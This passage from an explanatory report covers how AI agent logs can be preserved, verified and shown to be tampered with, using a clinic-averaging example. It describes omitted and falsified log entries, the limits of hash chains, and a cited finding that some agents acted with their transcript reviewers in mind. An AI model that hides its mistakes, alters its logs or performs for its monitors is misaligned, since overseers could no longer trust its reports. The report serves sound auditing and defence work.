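The clinic script is simpler to replay because it doesn't call a model. A reviewer needs the script, the same versions of its packages, and the six recorded outcomes, which are five replies and a timeout. With these inputs, the script again stores 100 for the timeout, and the mean is 93.3. If the reviewer replaces the timeout with a reply of 40, the mean becomes 83.3. Together the two runs show that the timeout caused the error. Querying the clinics again might not reproduce the error, because clinic 6 might answer and the fallback line wouldn't run.

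Local execution makes such a replay possible, but someone still has to save the state, because the next day's run may overwrite the table and a routine update may change a package. Claude Code keeps snapshots of files, and Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* explains that users can restore them with the /rewind command. This does not restore earlier packages or the state of a clinic's database. Codex has a command for resuming a session, which reloads the transcript, plan and approvals so that the agent can continue, but does not repeat the old steps.

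A saved copy of a hosted container might preserve the environment better than a laptop in daily use would. Even Kitaru, a dedicated tool, does not guarantee that it captures everything in a program's memory or every file the program depends on.

Steps that call a remote model are harder to repeat because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model, and even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. A user who downloads a model can keep its exact weights and repeat the step more closely, but the model is usually less capable.

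### Secrets, neglect and doubt

An agent's log records whatever the agent handles. Anthropic warns that Claude Code doesn't encrypt its transcripts. If a tool reads a file of passwords or a command prints an access key, the value goes into the transcript, where only the operating system's file permissions protect it. Apache lists similar leaks, including personal data that an agent prints while its developer is debugging. If the clinics had sent lists of patients instead of counts, every copy of the log could have contained medical records.

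Anthropic suggests keeping transcripts for a shorter time, turning them off, or blocking the agent from reading credential files. Blocking is best for an auditor, because the other two remove the evidence along with the secrets. A workflow can also collect less data. If each clinic sends only a total, the log contains no patient records but is still enough to check the report.

Sharing a log creates more copies of it. Claude Code sometimes asks users whether Anthropic may look at their session. According to Anthropic, if the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the main transcript, any sub-agents' transcripts and the raw log file. It first removes access keys that match known patterns, but it sends file contents as they are. Anthropic keeps the upload for up to six months.

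Many users will never look at their logs. Pearce writes that most people have never opened one of Claude Code's session files. An unread log can't prevent a mistake, but someone can use it later to settle a dispute, and a program can check it for rows without a successful reply. Losing logs is easier to prevent than leaving them unread. Vaughan describes a short script that copies each day's Codex sessions to central storage. The script should leave the originals in place, because moving or compressing a session's file prevents Codex from resuming it.

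Running code locally doesn't prevent it from substituting values either. The fallback line would store 100 on a laptop just as it would on a server. Keeping the script and its log improves the chance of finding a substitution but gives no reason to expect fewer substitutions.

An outsider may also doubt a record that the user controls, because the user could edit a plaintext transcript, and so could an agent with permission to change the user's files. A manager at clinic 6 might trust a log held by the provider more, although the provider has its own interest in how its agent appears. Darinor recommends storage that lets the harness add entries but doesn't let the agent change them. Chains of fingerprints and outside witnesses can also make later changes detectable.

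### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some logging compulsory, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. It uses "provider" for whoever develops such a system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for whoever uses it professionally. As adopted in 2024, three articles set out the duties:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
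| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for the same minimum period |

Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and monitor its use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not explicitly require logging the reply to every tool call, so a compliant log might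 not be detailed enough to reveal a placeholder step.

High-risk systems include those for certain uses, listed in Annex III of the Act, in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They also include AI in some products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system that ranks emergency patients for treatment would be high-risk, but a workflow that averages daily admissions ordinarily would not.

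Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep only the logs under their control. A hospital that ran such a system on its own machines would therefore have to keep the logs for at least six months. If those logs were Claude Code transcripts, the default 30-day retention period would be too short.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in technical standards and in setting up national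 oversight made compliance more burdensome than expected. A grace period also covers many systems on the market before the new dates.

### The clinic report a year later

Suppose someone questions the clinic report a year after the run. The user still has the report, but the other evidence depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What else remains | What the user can establish |
|---|---|---|
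| Hosted run, records expired | Nothing | The six listed figures average 93.3 |
| Hosted run, transcript kept, container gone | The script's text, its printed output and the agents' messages | The script stores 100 when a request fails |
| Local run, default 30-day deletion | The table and script, if the agent saved them in the project folder | The same, if the script survived |
| Local run, transcripts kept | The script's text, its output, the messages and perhaps the working files | The same, with a better chance of running the script again |
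| Local run, each reply and the environment saved | All of this plus the six outcomes | Clinic 6 timed out, and the script stored 100 in its place |

A hosted run with a surviving transcript is better for auditing than a local run with default settings, so retention matters more here than where the code ran.

Finding the fallback line doesn't prove that the figure is invented, because clinic 6 could really have reported 100. Suppose that 5% of requests fail and that a genuine count is exactly 100 on 1% of days. A failed request then produces a 100 in 5% of runs, and a genuine reply does in 0.95%. The chance that the 100 is invented is 5 ÷ 5.95, or about 84%. If the transcript also shows that the script ran for 33 seconds instead of about three, a timeout becomes much more likely. If the six request outcomes are on file, the user can check whether clinic 6's request failed instead of estimating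 the chance.

A hosted run can provide the same proof if the script writes each reply and error to a file and the user downloads that file before the container expires. None of these arrangements would give the user the true count of 40, because clinic 6 never sent that number.

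## Whether the log itself can be trusted

If the user shows clinic 6's manager a log in which the clinic's request timed out, the manager may doubt the log. The harness could have failed to record a second request that succeeded, or it could have recorded a reply as a timeout. The user could also have edited the file once the argument started. Each doubt concerns a different property:

| Property | Meaning | A log that lacks only this property |
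|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every relevant step is in the log | The harness omits a second request to clinic 6, but its other entries are correct and nobody changes them |
| Accurate | Each entry describes what happened | A bug records every timeout as "empty reply, ok", but each step has an entry and nobody changes it |
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it | An administrator converts all the times to another time zone, but every entry is still there and still correct |

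An alteration usually matters because it makes the log inaccurate, as when "timeout" is replaced with "100, ok", or incomplete, as when the entry is deleted.

Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such logs in SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent that accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three calls in one reply, the harness refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Every entry was true, and nothing in the logs showed that calls were missing. Across the study, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

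### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident by computing each record's fingerprint from the record and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and H computes the fingerprint. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a system that uses this formula with the standard function SHA-256 as H. The system first writes each record in a fixed format, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different fingerprint.

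The table applies the formula to three records from the clinic log, using short, made-up fingerprints. Someone has changed the second record from "clinic 6 timed out" to "clinic 6 returned 100".

| Record | Fingerprint stored in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clinic 5 returned 91 | 3d90 | 3d90 |
| **2. Clinic 6 timed out → returned 100** | **b7f2** | **58c1** |
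| 3. Orchestrator started the analysing agent | e614 | 0a9d |

The third fingerprint changes even though the third record is the same, because it depends on the second fingerprint. In a longer log, every later fingerprint would change too. A reviewer who recomputes the chain sees that b7f2 no longer matches its record.

However, the editor can compute fingerprints too. If they replace b7f2 with 58c1 and e614 with 0a9d, the chain is consistent again. The reviewer can detect this only by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy of e614 that the editor couldn't reach. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges this limit in its own log. Its chain detects accidental damage and edits by people without special access, but anyone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain.

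Deleting the newest records is even easier, because it requires no recalculation. The first two records of a valid three-record chain still form a valid chain.

### Signatures, Merkle trees and witnesses

A digital signature requires a secret key, so an agent that can write to the log but can't read the key can't produce a valid replacement. The holder of the key still can, so if the user holds it, a signature doesn't protect the clinic manager from the user.

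A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, covers every record. To prove that a record is one of 1,024, someone needs only the record and ten other fingerprints, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The user could prove to the manager that the timeout entry belongs to the log without disclosing the other clinics' figures, provided the manager has reason to trust the root.

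An outside witness can provide that reason. A draft specification on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes a witness as an independent party that checks successive roots for consistency and signs them. The witness publishes its signatures where the log's operator can't change them. If the user gave a fingerprint to a witness on the day of the run, the manager could confirm that the timeout entry was in the log before anyone questioned the report.

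Records added after the last externally stored fingerprint can still be removed without detection. *CATP* (2026) tests this on a log of 600 entries, with fingerprints stored externally after entries 200 and 400. The log's built-in check passed both when the log was cut to 550 entries and when it was cut to 350. An auditor with the fingerprint from entry 400 could detect the cut to 350, because the remaining entries can't reproduce that fingerprint, but not the cut to 550, which removed only newer entries. Each externally stored bundle was under 200 bytes, so storing fingerprints often takes little space, but the released tool only prepares the bundles and has no component that publishes them regularly.

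Chains can also allow sensitive data to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log whose fingerprints cover a digest of each message instead of the message itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the message, keeps the digest and adds a record of the erasure. Reviewers can still verify the chain, but they can no longer read the message.

### What a valid chain can't establish

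If a harness writes a false record, the chain preserves it and still verifies. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to aider, another programming agent, and making its harness falsify its log during the run. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness omitted the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

A step that never reaches the log leaves no break in the chain of records, because the harness links the next record to the last one it wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident logging system, therefore lists completeness as a non-goal.

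A crash can remove records too. Shaw studied a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and records the decision. In one setup, the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. Across five runs with a crash, the system lost the records of seven decisions it had already sent to the agent's software, and every chain still passed verification.

With the safer setting, the service answered only after the record was on disk. Shaw ran this version 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, sent about 156,000 requests, and found no answered decision missing from the log. The safeguard limited one customer to about 58 decisions per second on the test laptop. It also caused the log to include 287 decisions that the agent's software never received. An entry in this log therefore shows that the service made a decision, but not that the tool call ran.

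Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that better protection of an agent's own log can't solve the problem of omissions. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and consider two possible histories:

1. The agent sends emails A and B, both with approval, and logs them.
2. The agent does the same, but also sends email C without approval and doesn't log it.

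The log, including its fingerprints and signatures, is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

Refuting such a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One authentic email sent without approval is enough, provided the record of approvals is complete. Completeness also matters for clinic 6. The timeout entry shows that one request failed, but to conclude that the clinic never replied, a reviewer also needs evidence that no later request is missing from the log. Clinic 6's own server log could provide that evidence, because neither the agents nor the user wrote it.

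A second record can expose a gap without showing what caused it. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The log's signature is valid, so only the gateway record reveals the fourth email. But people also use that account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it.

### Comparing the log with an outside record

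Dai and colleagues used a program outside the harness to keep a second record of programming agents' activity. The program logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared this record with the harness's own log. An item found only in the outside record had been omitted from the harness's log, and an item found only in the harness's log had been invented or altered.

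They first tested how well readers could detect changes without the outside record. They made one careful change in each of 115 logs and showed readers the changed and original versions separately:

| Reader | Changed logs flagged | Original logs flagged | Likelihood ratio, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 2 |
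| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 4 |

The researchers fixed their rules for comparing logs with the outside record before collecting a new set of logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 changes. The check for inventions and alterations flagged none of the 84 unchanged logs, though that result is also consistent with a false-positive rate of about 4%. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84, all because of calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.

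The comparison needs rules for each log format, because harnesses legitimately add some text. The rules written in advance wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unchanged logs in an earlier set, mostly because of one harmless condition. After the researchers read those logs and added exceptions, only one flag remained. An auditor working with an unfamiliar harness should therefore expect many false alarms at first.

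Operating-system records are most useful when the harness also gives the model false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues altered the output of a software test before it reached the model or the log, so that a failed test would appear to have passed. The record of model traffic contained the same false result, but the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and indicated no change in 14 control runs.

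To compare an agent's log with the operating system's, software has to match entries that describe the same event. Wei, Shen and colleagues, in *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, use synchronised clocks and shared identifiers, such as process numbers, file paths and network addresses. For the clinic run, the matches might look like this:

| Entry in the agent's log | Matching operating-system record |
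|---|---|
| The script ran for 33 seconds | A process started and ended 33 seconds later |
| The script queried six clinics | The process tried to connect to six addresses |
| Five clinics replied | Data arrived from five of the addresses |
| The script saved the table | The process wrote to the table's file |

If the agent's log falsely recorded a reply of 100 from clinic 6 and no data had arrived from the clinic's address, the operating system's records would contradict the log. If data had arrived, the operating system would usually have no readable copy of the count, because most web traffic is encrypted. It also would not record that the 100 came from a fallback line.

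Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, tested a related system on ten multi-agent scenarios of their own. Its F1 score was 85.3% for identifying the individual items involved in an attack and 66.7% for the complete path. The gap suggests that linking events into a whole path is harder than finding suspicious ones. Both scores measure attack detection, so they don't show how often the method would find a false log entry.

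### Who holds the log

Anyone who can rewrite the log can remove evidence against themselves, so its value depends on who needs to rely on it.

| Who holds the log | Whom this protects | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Nobody | The agent can hide its own mistakes |
| The user | The user, if the provider loses or changes its copy | The clinic manager has to trust the user |
| The provider | The manager, against edits by the user | Both have to trust the provider's account of its own product |
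| A third party | The user and the manager, if both trust it | The third party receives all the data, which may be confidential |
| The user, with a third party holding fingerprints | The user against loss, and the manager against later rewriting | Neither can detect an entry that was false or missing from the start |

An agent may have a reason to interfere with its log. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some OpenAI agents acted with reviewers of their transcripts in mind.

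Append-only storage protects old entries, but outsiders still have to trust whoever runs it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about organisations' own logs. It proposes storing fingerprints on a blockchain, a database maintained jointly by many parties, and says that trusted timestamping services and public transparency logs may offer similar protection.

Users can also check their own log against a provider's copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the runs whose comparison rules they had fixed in advance. Each copy matched their outside record byte for byte. For the clinic run, such copies would confirm what the models received and wrote, including the fallback line if a model call contained the script. They would confirm the timeout only if the script's output had gone back to the model.

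### Halo-record and current practice

Brian Kuan's *halo-record* is an open-source Python package that combines a hash chain with an optional witness. It adds a record to a file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each record includes the fingerprint of the one before it, and the first record has 64 zeros in that place. Anyone with the file can check the chain without a key.

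The witness receives only the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If the user later deletes the last ten records, the count no longer matches, and if the user rewrites an earlier record and recomputes the chain, the fingerprint no longer matches. A witness can show that records have disappeared since its last check, but it can't detect a step that the package never recorded, so the documentation's claim that this "proves completeness" is too strong.

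Halo-record stores fingerprints and redacted summaries of a tool's inputs instead of the inputs themselves. This protects confidential data, but a log of the clinic run might omit the fallback line. A reviewer who had the script could use its fingerprint to confirm that it was the one the agent used, but a reviewer without the script could not learn from the fingerprint what the code did.

Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, reports that most early adopters are engineers and security researchers trying it out. Users can run their own witness, but that doesn't protect a customer against the user who runs it. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that outside witnesses are necessary. The mathematics of hash chains does support his argument, however.

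Protection of this kind is still rare. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent traces, distinguish traces that are merely logged from those that are tamper-evident or attested (certified by secure hardware or another party). They found little reporting of either protection in the 71 works they reviewed. They selected these works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems, and a system can have protections that its paper doesn't mention.

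Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by having a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The model found none, since thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind and the other three kept only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A second model, from another company, also found none. Developers can add a tool such as halo-record to a framework, but users can't assume that an ordinary agent log has this protection.

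### Identifying an author when no log survives

Text often survives without its log, for example when someone copies part of a report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), which marks text as agents write it so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage.

A language model writes by scoring possible next tokens and choosing among the likely ones. IET gives each agent a secret key. The key and the preceding few tokens determine which scores IET raises slightly and which it lowers slightly. The resulting pattern is hard to detect from a single token but becomes detectable over a passage.

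The auditor has a registry that links each agent to its key. For each token in position j, the auditor calculates x_j(a), a measure of how well the token fits agent a's pattern, and then averages it over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)]

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that window. Changes in the gap between the two highest averages suggest where one agent's passage ends and another's begins.

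Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations among four, five or six agents, in three arrangements for each number:

| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Two language models that read the unmarked text | 19% to 32% |
| A statistical model of each agent's style | 73% to 77% |
| Two earlier marking methods | 74% to 84% |
| IET | 82% to 87% |

Another measure, IoU, divides the number of tokens the method correctly assigns to an agent by the number that belong to that agent or are assigned to it. IET averaged 0.81 to 0.84 on this measure. In the same settings, it assigned 2 to 7 percentage points more tokens correctly than the better of the two earlier marking methods. The marks did not significantly change accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, though the researchers checked this only with a small Llama model.

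They also tested whether IET helps find the agent responsible for a failure, using the Who&When dataset. With the agents' names intact, three methods identified the right agent in 33% to 54% of marked transcripts. Accuracy was at most 4% without names or marks, and 22% to 24% when IET restored the names. The methods still rarely found the exact step, with 4% to 15% accuracy, compared with 3% to 10% without marks.

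IET works only if every agent uses its key during the run and someone keeps the registry. A user of a remote model would normally need the provider to build IET in. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery. Short passages are also difficult because they contain few tokens to average. A table that software inserts from a file carries no new marks.

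Even with perfect accuracy, IET would identify only which agent wrote a passage. If the writing agent retyped the clinic table, IET would attribute the 100 to the writing agent, although the number came from the fetching agent's script.
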